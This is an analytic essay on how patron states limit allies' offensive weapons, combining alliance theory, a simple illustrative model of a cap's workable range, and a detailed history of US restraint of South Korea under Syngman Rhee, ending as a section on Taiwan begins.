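# Limiting an ally's offensive weapons to stop it acting alone: when such caps hold, and what they imply for allied AI

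## Why a great power limits its own ally, and when a limit can last

A great power that protects a smaller state usually arms it as well. The arms help the smaller state hold off an attacker and let its protector station fewer troops there. But an army that can repel an invasion can sometimes also invade, and a government with a strong army and a powerful ally may decide to settle an old claim by force. Great powers have therefore sometimes limited an ally's offensive weapons while arming it.

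A capability cap is a limit that the stronger state in an alliance, the patron, places on the type, number, range or supply of its ally's offensive means. It is meant to prevent unilateral use, meaning the ally's use of force without the patron's consent. A patron wants its ally to be strong, up to a point, unlike rivals who sign an arms control treaty because each wants the other weaker, or victors who disarm a defeated enemy to make it harmless. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding how strong the ally should be.

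### Four forms of cap

The bluntest limit is to withhold a type of weapon. The patron sells fighters but no bombers, or artillery but no long-range missiles. While the patron is the only supplier, it has little to inspect because it knows what it has shipped. The limit weakens once the ally builds the missing weapon or buys it from someone else.

A numerical limit lets the ally have a weapon but caps its number, range or weight. The limit can cover weapons the ally makes itself, and the two governments can raise or lower it as the threat changes. However, someone has to count the weapons, and the ally has to allow the counting.

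Under rationing, the ally owns its tanks and guns, but the patron delivers fuel, ammunition and spare parts in small lots, enough for training and a short period of fighting. The ally can start a war but cannot sustain it without further deliveries, which the patron can quickly increase or reduce. Rationing also weakens the ally's defence, because the same shortages apply if it is attacked, and it has to trust the patron to release more supplies in time.

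Under use control, the ally holds the weapon but the patron keeps a say over its use through command (the ally's units serve under the patron's general), consent (the ally's government promises to ask first) or a technical lock (the weapon needs a code that only the patron has). These arrangements differ considerably in strength, and a lock depends less on the ally's good faith than a promise does. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To arm or to ally?*, discuss end-use agreements, in which the recipient of arms accepts conditions on how it will use them. They warn that the recipient can break such an agreement in a crisis and that the patron may struggle to verify the breach.

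### Entrapment, abandonment and moral hazard

A patron fears entrapment, which happens when an ally draws it into a war it did not want. The ally fears abandonment, which happens when it needs its patron's help and does not get it. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, built an account of alliances around these two terms, which are now standard, and credited Michael Mandelbaum with introducing them three years earlier.

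A patron that backs its ally firmly eases the fear of abandonment but raises the danger of entrapment, because support can make an ally more intransigent, much as concessions can make an opponent push harder. The patron can restrain the ally by threatening to stay out of its wars, but an adversary who learns of the threat may be emboldened. Snyder observed that a state gains bargaining power over its ally from a weak and ambiguous commitment, but leverage over its adversary from a firm and explicit one, and the same commitment has to serve both purposes.

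A cap on an ally's offensive weapons seems to let the patron promise plainly to defend the ally, with less worry that the promise will encourage it to attack, because the ally would lack the means.

A cap on offensive weapons also helps when the patron's threat to stay out of a war is unconvincing, since an ally that knows its value to the patron can discount that threat. The weaker state depends on its patron directly, for troops and weapons. The patron depends on the ally in a way Snyder called indirect, because it has a strategic interest in keeping the ally out of a rival's hands. During the Cold War, the United States did not need West European armies to defend its own territory, but it did need Western Europe to stay out of Soviet control.

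Moral hazard is economists' term for the way protection encourages risk. A fully insured driver, for example, has less reason to drive carefully. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson applies the idea to alliances, arguing that a protected state grows more belligerent because its protector has promised military support if fighting breaks out, and so will bear part of the burden. Patrons know this and write their treaties accordingly. Of 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member, Benson counts only 74 that promised help whatever the circumstances. Another 139 promised help only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 left open whether the signatories had to fight at all.

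Ambiguity of that last sort can be deliberate. It gives the ally a reason to avoid provoking anyone, because its patron may not come, and it gives the adversary a reason not to attack, because the patron might. Benson disputes the older view that vague promises invite war because an adversary takes them for weakness. That view ignores the ally's own behaviour.

*Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013) gives evidence that the wording of a promise matters. It examines how likely states were to initiate a militarised dispute against the country their alliance was meant to deter, focusing on revisionist states, which are dissatisfied with the existing division of territory or some other good. Revisionist leaders with an unconditional promise of support started more disputes than those with a conditional promise or no promise of support. Earlier work had found no emboldening effect,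 but it had grouped conditional and unconditional treaties together, which would hide a difference between them.

This result needs careful interpretation because a militarised dispute can fall far short of war, and some formal work on bargaining suggests that a confident ally mostly demands more in negotiations. States also don't receive treaties at random. Benson and colleagues themselves argue that unconditional pacts tend to arise where a partner thinks its ally needs the freedom to be provocative, so some of the aggression may have preceded the promise. Still, the pattern fits the mechanism, and it gives a patron reason to consider the support its ally expects as well as the weapons it has.

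A patron that removed all emboldenment would also weaken deterrence. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay show in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that moral hazard can produce deterrence. An aggressor may leave a state alone because an ally's resources have made that state more willing to fight. If an ally is too timid to start a war, aggressors may also doubt that it would resist an attack. Scholars dispute how often entrapment happens, and according to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* they have identified no American war that meets the strict definition. But fear of entrapment is enough to give a patron a motive for a cap.

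### Arms, a pact, or both

A patron can support an ally with a promise to fight, with weapons, or with both. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues call this choice the patron's dilemma, because the patron wants to make the ally secure without being dragged into its wars. Arms are easier to adjust than treaties, which take time to negotiate and ratify and then change little. Arms shipments can start quickly, and the patron can vary their size and type from year to year.

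On their account, the patron's decision depends on whether the client's main enemy also threatens the patron's core interests, and whether the client can deter or beat that enemy with what it has and will soon have. The two yes-or-no answers combine to give four predictions. In the table, "costly" arms are transfers with at least two of these features: large size, offensive weapons, and a standing arrangement that both sides expect to continue.

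| | Military balance unfavourable to the client | Military balance favourable to the client |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests highly compatible** | Defence pact and costly arms | Defence pact without costly arms |
| **Interests somewhat compatible** | Costly arms without an unconditional pact | Neither |

A great power can give most of its military aid to states with which it has no alliance treaty, as the United States did in 2015. Its thirty-two treaty allies received 2 per cent of its foreign military financing, while five states without a treaty received over 90 per cent. Israel, one of the five, received 55 per cent of the total.

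Caps fall mostly in the right-hand column and the lower row. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues argue that when the client already has the upper hand, further costly arms add little to deterrence and may encourage the client to press its claims. When the client is weak but has enemies the patron does not share, the patron will send weapons but prefer defensive ones. If the patron believes its client is revisionist, the theory predicts tighter conditions on the alliance and tighter arms limits in all four cells.

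Supplying offensive weapons also raises a patron's risk of entrapment, even before anyone fires them. In the article's usage, offensive weapons favour mobility over protection or firepower, while defensive ones limit a client's ability to take territory or strike first. An adversary that sees a patron supply offensive weapons may conclude that the patron approves of the client's aims, or may blame the patron for whatever the client does with the weapons and retaliate against both.

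This theory is based on American archives and two clients, Taiwan and Israel, and it assumes that the patron always wants to preserve the status quo. It predicts when a patron will withhold weapons, but it does not establish how much the patron can withhold before the ally becomes unsafe, which is the first thing a capped ally would want to know.

In *Powerplay*, Victor Cha (2009) uses the title word for an asymmetric alliance that a great power builds to gain the greatest possible control over the smaller ally's actions. After 1945 the United States joined Western Europe in a collective pact but allied with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan separately. The Asian alliances were partly meant to contain the Soviet Union. Cha argues that they were also meant to restrain fiercely anticommunist rulers who might start a war to strengthen their position at home, such as Syngman Rhee in South Korea,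 who spoke openly of marching north.

American officials ruled out abandoning such rulers because they believed in the domino theory, the idea that one small country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours. They moved closer instead. In *Powerplay*, a 2016 public conversation about Cha's later book, Cha and Myers describe the method. The United States would give economic, political and military help, let the ally come to depend on it, then increase or reduce it whenever the ally looked likely to act alone. In Cha's example, President Eisenhower refused to approve a shipment of aircraft to Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan, until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. Acting through a group of allies would have weakened that leverage. Cha acknowledges that such attempts succeeded only some of the time.

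### Can anyone tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one?

A cap on offensive weapons requires someone to be able to tell which weapons are offensive. Robert Jervis examined this problem in the 1970s in his work on the security dilemma, in which the precautions one state takes tend to make its neighbours less safe. The dilemma is much less severe if the weapons that protect a country differ from those that threaten others, because each state can then protect itself without alarming anyone.

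Under Jervis's test, a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep the other side out without being able to enter enemy territory. Fortifications, fixed guns and systems that warn of attack meet this test. Heavy mobile artillery is especially useful to an attacker, who has to break through strong positions, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Short-range fighters and anti-aircraft missiles fall somewhere in between, because they cannot reach deep into another country but can protect an advancing army.

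Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent a great deal of time trying to sort offensive weapons from defensive ones, with little success. Some concluded that any weapon can serve either purpose and that only a state's intentions matter. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons clearly belong in one category or the other, even if no precise line divides them. His answer seems the better one for a patron, which usually needs to judge only whether a particular weapon, in a particular ally's hands and on a particular border, would help more with attack or with defence.

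Even then, Jervis gives three good reasons why a peaceful state may want offensive arms. Attack may be so much cheaper than defence that holding a line is too expensive. The state may have to retake land it lost in the opening days of a war. Or the enemy may refuse to make peace until it has suffered losses on its own soil. In any of these cases, a ban on offensive weapons can leave the state unable to defend itself adequately.

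### A small model of when a cap can work

These ideas can be combined in a simple illustrative calculation, which uses invented numbers and is not a result from the literature. Suppose that force comes in units of equal worth, so that one number can describe an ally's strength.

The self-defence floor is the least force with which the ally can defend itself, given the threat and the help it can count on. Call the force needed to meet the threat D and the patron's reliable help G. The ally must supply the rest:

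floor = D − G

The attack threshold is the level of force at which attacking alone begins to look worthwhile to the ally. Call the force needed to carry out an attack unaided W. The ally may hope that the patron will join in once the war has begun, so let P be the help the patron could bring to such a war and q the probability, in the ally's own estimate, that it would bring it. Then:

threshold = W − qP

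A cap works only if it is set between the floor and the threshold. A cap below the floor leaves the ally unable to defend itself, which gives it a strong reason to evade the limit. A cap at or above the threshold doesn't prevent what the patron set it to prevent.

In this example, D = 60, G = 30, W = 70, P = 40 and q = 0.5. The floor is 60 − 30 = 30, and the threshold is 70 − (0.5 × 40) = 50. Any cap between 30 and 50 lets the ally defend itself but not attack with good prospects. The patron picks 40, the middle of the range. The table changes one value at a time.

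| Situation | Floor | Threshold | Room for a cap | A cap of 40 is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 30 | 50 | 20 | within the range |
| Threat rises, D = 85 | 55 | 50 | none | 15 below the floor |
| Ally certain of rescue, q = 1 | 30 | 30 | none | 10 above the threshold |
| Patron halves its help, G = 15 | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5 below the floor |

The same cap can fail in two opposite ways. If the threat to the ally grows or the great power's guarantee weakens, an unchanged cap leaves the ally exposed. If the ally is certain the great power will rescue it, it is safe at home but tempted to act alone abroad, and lowering the cap to curb that temptation would leave it with only the minimum it needs for defence.

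Subtracting the floor from the threshold shows what the room for a cap consists of:

room = (W − D) + (G − qP)

The first bracket is the extra force needed to attack rather than defend, which is Jervis's subject. It is large where terrain and technology favour the defender, and the patron then has more room for error. The second bracket is the gap between the help the ally expects if it is the victim and the help it expects if it is the aggressor. A conditional treaty is meant to widen this gap. With the starting values, each bracket contributes 10.

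On this account, a firmer promise does not by itself make a cap easier to set. Suppose the patron raises its reliable help from 30 to 40, and the ally in response raises its estimate of rescue from 0.5 to 0.75. The floor falls to 20 and the threshold to 40. The room between them is still 20 units, but both are lower, so the patron would have to choose a smaller cap. The room grows only if the patron can persuade its ally that it will help in a defensive war and stay out of any other. Persuading the ally is hard, especially when each side in a border clash blames the other for starting it.

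The patron does not wholly control q either. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* notes that great powers have tools for staying out of a war, such as treaty loopholes and restrictions on military aid, but that leaders may join anyway because they fear inaction would damage their credibility. An ally can see this, and may even attack from weakness because it expects its patron to step in rather than let it lose. W is then no longer a good guide to the ally's choices, since the ally does not need to believe it could win.

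Negotiators have looked for a range like this before, though between rivals. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, except Hawaii. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as a strength too small for attack and sufficient for defence. By 1930 the two governments were quarrelling over whether Japan should have 60 or 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers. Japan's spokesman held that the lower figure made an American attack possible. When the range is narrow, small differences in the numbers can cause great fear, and each side has a motive to set the floor where it suits.

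The calculation above leaves out time, which can matter more than any of the numbers. Smith's *Arms Transfers and the Dynamics of Intervention* formally models an ally that has its patron's support today but expects to lose it. Such an ally may strike early, while it can still draw the patron in. Arming it can remove this motive, because a well-armed ally has less to fear from being left alone. In the numbers above, an ally capped at 40 that expects G to drop from 30 to 15 is secure now but will be 5 units short later. A patron that plans to withdraw therefore does better to raise the cap before it leaves. If it keeps the cap while letting its commitment fade, it gives the ally the incentive for war that the cap was supposed to remove.

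### Whether the ally will keep to it

A cap in the right place still has to survive the ally's temptation to break it, by hiding a stockpile, say, or developing a missile in secret. A rough test is that the ally complies if

chance of detection × support it would lose > gain from breaking the cap

Suppose the ally values the support it could lose at 10 and the gain from cheating at 6, measured in value rather than units of force. If the chance of detection is 0.8, the expected loss from cheating is 8, which exceeds the gain, so the ally keeps the cap. If the chance falls to 0.4, the expected loss is only 4 and the ally breaks the cap. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of detection is 0.6.

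How easily a patron can detect a breach depends partly on what the cap covers. Inspectors can count warships, which look unlike merchant vessels and take years to build. A component with ordinary civilian uses is much harder to track, and an ally may refuse the close inspection needed because inspectors would also see things the cap doesn't cover. Detection also depends on the form of the cap. A patron that rations shells from its own depots learns something about consumption from each new request, while one that relies on a promise about use may learn of a breach only after the attack.

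The support an ally stands to lose by cheating depends on the kind of dependence Cha describes. An ally that can buy elsewhere loses less if its patron withdraws support. The threat of losing support also deters the ally only to the extent that it believes the patron would carry it out. If the ally thinks the patron would punish detected cheating only half the time, the expected loss at a detection chance of 0.8 falls from 8 to 4, and compliance fails even though the inspectors are doing their job. Indirect dependence weakens the threat further, because the more the patron needs the ally, the less convincing the penalty is.

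Finally, the gain from cheating rises with the threat. An ally well above its floor gains mainly the option of a military adventure, while one below the floor gains its own safety. If the ally has 10 at stake and a rise in D lifts its gain from 6 to 9, a detection chance of 0.8 no longer suffices, and the patron needs one above 0.9. The patron could instead threaten to take more away, but threatening to withdraw protection lowers the ally's estimate of G, which raises both the floor and the temptation to cheat. Raising the cap or giving more reliable help would address the ally's shortfall, which is the cause of the temptation.

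### When the same weapon serves both purposes

The weakest part of the model is its single scale of force, on which the patron can raise the ally's strength until the ally is safe and stop before it becomes dangerous. This is reasonable for a large army with many interchangeable parts, where 40 brigades might hold a frontier and 50 might cross it, but much less reasonable for one decisive weapon.

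An ally may face an enemy that can bombard its cities from launchers deep inside enemy territory. If interceptors cannot stop enough of the missiles, the ally's best defence is to destroy the launchers, which takes long-range missiles or aircraft. The same weapons would let it start a war with a surprise attack. For these weapons the floor lies at or above the threshold, so no limit on range can prevent the surprise attack and still allow the defence. Measuring only the ally's total strength would hide this problem, because extra infantry cannot destroy the launchers.

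The patron can sometimes avoid the choice by doing the job itself. It promises to strike the launchers with its own aircraft, which amounts to raising G for that one task, and the ally goes without the weapons. This works as long as the ally believes the promise. If the ally doesn't believe it and won't accept going undefended, then withholding weapons, capping their number and rationing them all fail, because they limit how much the ally has, while the danger depends on when and why the ally uses it.

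The only remaining option is use control, in which the ally holds the missile but the patron commands the unit, must consent to the missile's use, or keeps the code. The ally's old fear remains in a more specific form. A lock that blocks an unauthorised attack also blocks unauthorised use in defence, so the ally has to trust the patron to release the weapon in time.

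## South Korea, 1948 to 1960: weapons withheld, then supplies rationed

The United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea at the 38th parallel in 1945, when they accepted Japan's surrender there. By the end of 1948, each half had a government that claimed the whole country. Kim Il Sung, who ruled the North, asked Stalin several times during 1949 to approve an invasion of the South. Syngman Rhee, the president of the South, wanted to invade the North and said so. *Neglected Questions on the "Forgotten War"* (2011) traces this idea through his meeting with the American army secretary in February 1949, a visit to Tokyo a year later and a speech in March 1950.

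The United States therefore had an ally that might start a war as well as be attacked. Before the Korean War of 1950–53, it withheld whole types of weapons from South Korea. After the war, the South Korean army was far larger, so the United States restrained it by rationing its supplies and keeping it under an American general's command.

### Why the South had no tanks or fighters

The last American occupation troops left at the end of June 1949, and about 500 advisers stayed. Chuck Downs, a former Pentagon official, said in a 2000 Heritage Foundation lecture that Washington feared Rhee would attack the North to reunify the country, so it decided not to give him offensive weapons.

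According to the US Army history in Korean War Online's *The House Divided*, General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Far East, wanted a South Korean army that could keep order at home and offer "token resistance" to an invasion, but that nobody could plausibly call a threat to the North. He saw no need for a South Korean air force or navy, because neither had a role in internal security or could grow strong enough to beat its northern counterpart.

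When American officials turned down weapons, they often gave reasons other than restraining South Korea. In October 1949 South Korea's defence minister asked for 189 tanks. Colonel Wright, acting head of the American advisory group, advised against them because of the rough terrain, poor roads and primitive bridges. That same month another acting head, Colonel Baird, warned the American ambassador that North Korean gunners were placing their artillery just beyond the reach of the South's howitzers and shelling at will. Baird recommended fighters because the South had no defence against air attack.

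The United States did not supply the fighters. Acheson (1949), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea*, had already relayed the Army's position that it had supplied 20 light liaison planes and planned to supply no others. Rhee's government then bought ten training aircraft through private dealers. This was a very small case of substitution, in which an ally builds or buys elsewhere what its patron withholds. Allison (1950), in *The Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs (Allison)*, asked the Pentagon to lend instructors for the new planes but insisted that this would not mean supporting a separate Korean air force.

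Money was also short. Muccio (1949), in *The Ambassador in Korea (Muccio) to the Secretary of State*, complained that the Army's prices would reduce what a budget of about $10 million could buy, and that the cuts would take military support below a safe minimum. He worried most about spare parts and ammunition. Seoul added to the strain by recruiting nearly 100,000 soldiers when Washington had agreed to equip 65,000, so more men used each gun and the guns wore out faster. The two governments signed an aid agreement in January 1950, but only a few hundred dollars' worth of signal wire reached Korea before the war.

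Only part of the army's equipment shortage was a deliberate cap on its capability. The lack of truck parts, for example, was not meant to prevent a surprise attack and would have done little to stop one. Fear of what Rhee might do probably made it easier for American officials to refuse his requests, but thrift, slow administration and a mistaken view of the terrain would have left the army short of equipment anyway.

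Washington could also restrain Rhee through his need for American aid. In May 1949, after Rhee publicly implied that American occupation policy had caused the communist threat, the U.S. State Department (1949) told its ambassador to warn him that such statements could damage his requests for aid. According to Korean War Online, MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Willoughby, judged the following March that South Korea would not seriously consider starting a war while it would probably lose American aid by doing so. If Willoughby was right, dependence on aid was already holding Rhee back, and the United States could have armed him somewhat better at little extra risk.

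### The balance in June 1950

The figures below come from the Army history in Korean War Online's *Armed Forces of North and South Korea*.

| | North Korea | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanks** | 150 Soviet T-34s | None |
| **Heavy guns in a fully equipped division** | 48, some with a range of over 14,000 yards | 15 howitzers with a range of 8,200 yards |
| **Fighters and attack bombers** | 110 | None |
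| **Troops in combat divisions and assault units** | 89,000 | 65,000 |

The South's own 22 aircraft were liaison planes and trainers. An American adviser held about ten old Mustang fighters, but no Korean pilot had yet qualified to fly them in combat.

North Korea invaded on 25 June 1950 and took Seoul three days later. By then, according to Downs's lecture for the Heritage Foundation, the South's army had shrunk from 98,000 men to 22,000.

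The weapons limit contributed to this collapse. The infantry had bazookas and light anti-tank guns but no tanks to use against an armoured brigade, and they could not challenge the enemy's air force. The attack disproved the argument, made eight months earlier, that Korean terrain was unsuitable for tanks.

However, the North had other advantages. About a third of its soldiers were Korean veterans of the Chinese communist forces, and its army had roughly doubled in the six months before the attack. Only four of the South's eight divisions were near the border. The rest were scattered across the interior, where three were fighting guerrillas and still training in small units. About 15 per cent of the South's weapons and 35 per cent of its vehicles did not work. On the day of the invasion, the ambassador telegraphed his fear that the South's ammunition would run out within ten days (U.S. State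 Department, 1950).

The 189 tanks would have helped defend Seoul, but an army that could not keep its trucks running would have struggled to keep tanks running, and the Mustangs without pilots show that a weapon adds little until its crew is ready. The army could have absorbed ammunition, spare parts, anti-aircraft guns and stronger anti-tank weapons more easily. Most of these would also have been more useful for holding a line than for marching north, so Washington could have supplied them while still withholding tanks and bombers.

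Some American officials did not see how far the balance had shifted toward the North. In March 1950 General Roberts, head of the advisory group, still believed that the South's army was stronger than the North's and worried mainly about the North's aircraft. In June a senior aid official told the Senate that the South could meet any northern challenge. A week earlier, the ambassador had testified to senators that the North's tanks, aircraft and heavy weapons would bring it victory in a full-scale invasion.

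In the previous section's model, the threat had grown while the patron's reliable help had shrunk. American troops had left, and a memorandum in the Truman Library records officials telling a Korean envoy that a specific promise to defend his country was out of the question. Both changes raised the South's self-defence floor, but the United States left its limit on the South's weapons roughly where it was, well below that floor.

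Rhee had accepted the arrangement at first. Muccio (1949), in *The Special Representative in Korea (Muccio) to the Secretary of State*, reported in April 1949 that Rhee agreed his forces could defend the country with the promised aid. In August, Rhee wrote to President Truman that American officers said his forces had enough ammunition for two months, while his own officers said it would last two days. Like any ally asking for more weapons, Rhee had a motive to exaggerate, but in this case the United States would have been wise to check his claim.

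### The prisoners of June 1953

Shortly after the invasion, Rhee placed his armed forces under American command, as the Nautilus Institute's *The KMAG Advisor* recounts. They fought as part of the United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea. Three years later, the South Korean army had grown to about 580,000 men. The United States was by then negotiating an armistice that would leave Korea divided, and Rhee opposed it.

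On 18 June 1953 Rhee ordered South Korean guards to open the prison camps. Over several days about 27,000 North Korean prisoners who did not want to go home walked out. Their fate had been the hardest issue in the armistice talks, and Rhee had settled it without consulting his allies. The negotiators still signed the armistice on 27 July.

The release shows that unilateral action was a real possibility. The guards belonged to forces under the United Nations Command, but they obeyed Rhee when his orders conflicted with the command's policy. The release also shows a limit of rationing shells and fuel, since an ally can wreck its patron's diplomacy through acts that require neither, such as opening a gate.

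Washington responded by threatening Rhee and by promising him a defence treaty and more aid if he would tolerate the armistice for a time. It also considered removing him, and Park's dissertation describes a search for peace that risked turning into an American-sponsored coup.

### Three days of fighting

Rhee now controlled enough men to attack but not enough supplies to keep going. According to the October 1953 intelligence estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action of the Republic of Korea*, South Korea could sustain an all-out offensive for about three days. Its army was short of artillery, vehicles and modern aircraft and relied on the United Nations Command for almost all its supplies. *Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter* (Yungblud and Sadakov, 2021) reports that by June 1954 the American estimate had risen to about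 a week of active fighting.

In the State Department's *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea*, planners for the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, proposed to make it harder for South Korea to act alone by tightening American control of military stores and positioning American troops to restrain it. They hoped that a South Korean attack without American support would stop when the supplies ran out.

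Three days of supplies might still have been enough for Rhee, because he only needed to start a battle that the United States would then have to join. If Chinese and North Korean troops drove his army back, they might cut off American units or bomb American supply lines. South Korean troops might also seize American depots once their own were empty. So rationing could keep Rhee from winning alone, but it could not reliably keep him from drawing the United States into the war.

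Command of the Korean army had a similar weakness. An American general formally controlled its combat units, but according to the October estimate, Rhee could dismiss, arrest or try officers who defied him, and he had set up a military police command that let him bypass the general. Enough commanders would probably obey an order to attack, according to the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, said in the U.S. State Department's *United States Courses of Action in Korea* (1953) that some units might refuse. Refusals would have slowed an offensive but also left the United States responsible for the soldiers who stayed loyal to its command.

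Washington accordingly planned to try to learn early of any South Korean decision to attack and keep the order from reaching field commanders. The U.S. State Department's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief Far East* (1953) described the council's plan to General John Hull, who led the United Nations Command, and listed martial law and the detention of important Korean officials among the possible means. The message was for Hull's guidance and did not authorise him to act.

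### What NSC 170/1 told Rhee

President Eisenhower approved a formal policy, NSC 170/1, on 20 November 1953. Lay, in *U.S. Objectives and Courses of Action in Korea*, sets out what American officials were to tell Rhee would follow if his forces attacked:

- The United Nations Command would not support the operation, directly or indirectly.
- The United States would provide no military or logistic support for it.
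- All American economic aid would stop immediately.
- The United Nations commander would do whatever was necessary to keep his own forces out of the fighting and protect them.

If South Korea attacked anyway, the United States would also end military aid and do whatever else it could to block the offensive without endangering its own troops. It would tell the communist side that the United Nations Command was still observing the armistice. It would return to general war only if communist forces attacked in strength or their fighting with the South Koreans seriously endangered its troops.

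The last condition left Rhee some hope, because the Americans could promise not to support him but could not promise that a communist counter-attack would spare their troops. They also did not threaten to leave Korea. The Joint Chiefs had advised against that threat, and planners expected that a full withdrawal would eventually give the communists the whole peninsula. If Rhee asked whether the troops might go, officials were to answer that the United Nations Command would decide in its own interest and without consulting him. This was the kind of deliberate ambiguity Benson describes, directed at the ally.

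Vice President Nixon told Rhee in November 1953 that the United States would not support an attack, and Eisenhower repeated this in Washington in July 1954. Staats (1954), in *Progress Report on NSC 170/1 Korea*, also records that American generals told senior Korean officers the same thing and said they would not be fooled by an offensive disguised as a response to a communist attack. Warning the officers made sense because Rhee could not attack without them, and if they believed no supplies would follow, they had a strong professional reason to argue against an order to attack.

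American officials also asked Rhee for a written promise never to attack alone, and he refused to give one.

### The Agreed Minute

On 17 November 1954 the United States and South Korea initialled an Agreed Minute, which offered South Korea up to $700 million in economic and military aid for that fiscal year, over $100 million more than Washington had planned. The United States would also support South Korean armed forces of up to 720,000 men. In return, South Korea agreed to leave its forces under the operational control of the United Nations Command for as long as that command was responsible for the country's defence, unless both governments agreed to a change. The defence treaty between the two countries came into force the same day.

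The September draft in the U.S. State Department's *The Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1954) shows how much control the United States would keep over the weapons it supplied. The army would have 661,000 of the 720,000 men and the air force only 16,500. The United States would lend warships for up to five years and could reclaim them at any time if it decided they no longer served both countries' interests. Under an attached letter, it would also keep title to all the artillery in Korean hands. South Korea would get a wing of jet fighters, but Hull's command would decide when Korean pilots were ready for them.

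The United States, which had given South Korea no combat aircraft four years earlier, was now offering jets. It relied on command, ownership and the annual aid budget to influence how Rhee used his forces. The 720,000 figure capped only the number of men the United States would help support, and was a loose limit on offensive power.

Rhee bargained hard over the terms. In October, during a dispute over the exchange rate, his government cut off the local currency it had been advancing to American forces. He and his officials also protested that the force levels were too low and that the Americans were leaving too soon. According to Yungblud and Sadakov, the historian Tae Guyn Park believes the Minute mattered more to Eisenhower's government than the defence treaty did, because it contained the clause on command. That seems plausible, since the clause gave the United States some say over whether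 the ally it had committed to help started the war.

### "No longer practical"

By December 1954 the rationing had largely broken down. In a progress report, the Operations Coordinating Board, which monitored how departments carried out security policy, said it was "no longer practical" to restrict South Korea's material and ammunition as drastically as before. It also concluded that the South's potential for unilateral action had increased. Six American divisions had left or were leaving and two would remain, so the United States had less force in Korea to stop a South Korean attack.

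The two developments were probably connected. American policy was to build up South Korea's army so that most American troops could go home. Korean divisions that took over the front needed enough ammunition to hold it without waiting for the Americans to release more. The United States had to choose between keeping the army short of supplies and relying on it to defend the country, and it chose to rely on it.

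The board nonetheless thought an attack unlikely. South Korea had just agreed to leave its forces under American command, and it risked losing a great deal of aid under the Minute if it attacked. Domestic support for a war of unification had weakened. With fewer American soldiers in Korea, Rhee also had less chance of drawing them into a war against their will.

The withdrawal therefore raised both Rhee's attack threshold and South Korea's self-defence floor, and the higher floor made tight rationing harder to justify. The United States could safely let the army grow stronger as long as the threshold rose as fast as the floor. The board did not present this calculation, but its reasons for calm fit it well.

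The United States still treated a unilateral South Korean attack as a danger. General Hull asked for his secret instructions for handling such an attack to be revised, because he no longer had the forces to carry them out. A new draft policy from March 1955, in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Objectives and Courses of Action in Korea* (1955), repeated the warnings about support and aid and urged continued efforts to keep Korean forces under the United Nations Command.

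### Was Rhee bluffing?

In July 1954 Rhee wrote to John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that some of his generals were impatient for orders to go north. Ellis Briggs, the American ambassador, concluded that Rhee expected little American support for an offensive and was trying to win as many concessions as he could, Yungblud and Sadakov report. Rhee's earlier resistance to the armistice had helped him win a promised treaty and more aid, and he would have lost the leverage such threats gave him if he had pledged restraint in writing.

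Other Americans were less sure. In September 1954 the CIA reported plans for possible South Korean action to restart the war, and Hull thought an attempt likely in November. Eisenhower told his press secretary that he felt sorry for Rhee but could not let him start a war, and that he did not know whether the United States could restrain him indefinitely. No attack came, and in November the two governments signed the Agreed Minute. The reports do not prove that Rhee had decided to fight, because armies plan for operations that their governments never order.

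The October 1953 estimate in the U.S. State Department files gives the most convincing account of Rhee's threats to attack. It predicted that he would keep threatening war to strengthen his bargaining position. It also predicted that he would probably attack if he still thought the United States could not stay out, and would not if he became convinced that it could. On this view, the same threat could be serious in 1953 and mainly a bargaining tool a year later, because American warnings and withdrawals had changed what Rhee could expect, even though he still aimed to rule all Korea.

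Nobody can confirm this. Rhee never ordered an invasion, which could mean either that he was restrained or that he was bluffing. The prisoner release is the best reason to take his threats seriously, but it was a much smaller gamble than an invasion, and a large American army was still there to protect him from the consequences.

The bargaining continued after 1954. The United States later suspended the armistice clause that restricted new weapons and began to modernise its own forces in Korea. Rhee was pleased and immediately asked what his army would get, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive. He resigned in April 1960 after mass protests, without having invaded the North.

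American command of South Korean forces outlasted both Rhee's presidency and the rationing of supplies. In 1978, a year before Washington and Seoul agreed limits on South Korean missiles, the United Nations Command handed operational control to a new, jointly staffed Combined Forces Command. South Korea took back peacetime control of its forces in 1994. In 2026 an American general, with a Korean deputy, would still lead the combined forces in a war, although the two governments have agreed to give that post to a Korean general once South Korea meets certain military conditions. The restraint is weaker than it was in 1954, when the Agreed Minute put South Korean units under an American commander even in peacetime, which is when Rhee would have had to order any surprise attack. Today an American commander would take control of them only for a war, and only after both governments approve.

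## Taiwan since 1954: a promise to consult, and arms of a defensive kind

Chiang Kai-shek ruled China until the Communists defeated him in 1949, when he withdrew to Taiwan with what remained of his government and army. His Nationalist forces also held a few small islands near the mainland coast, including Quemoy and Matsu. Like Rhee in South Korea, Chiang meant to reunite his country by force and needed American help to do it. The United States wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands without fighting a war for the mainland.

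This was easier than in Korea because at least 130 kilometres of sea separate Taiwan from the mainland. An invading army would need landing ships and transport aircraft, and Chiang got most of his from the United States.

### How Chiang came to offer restraint

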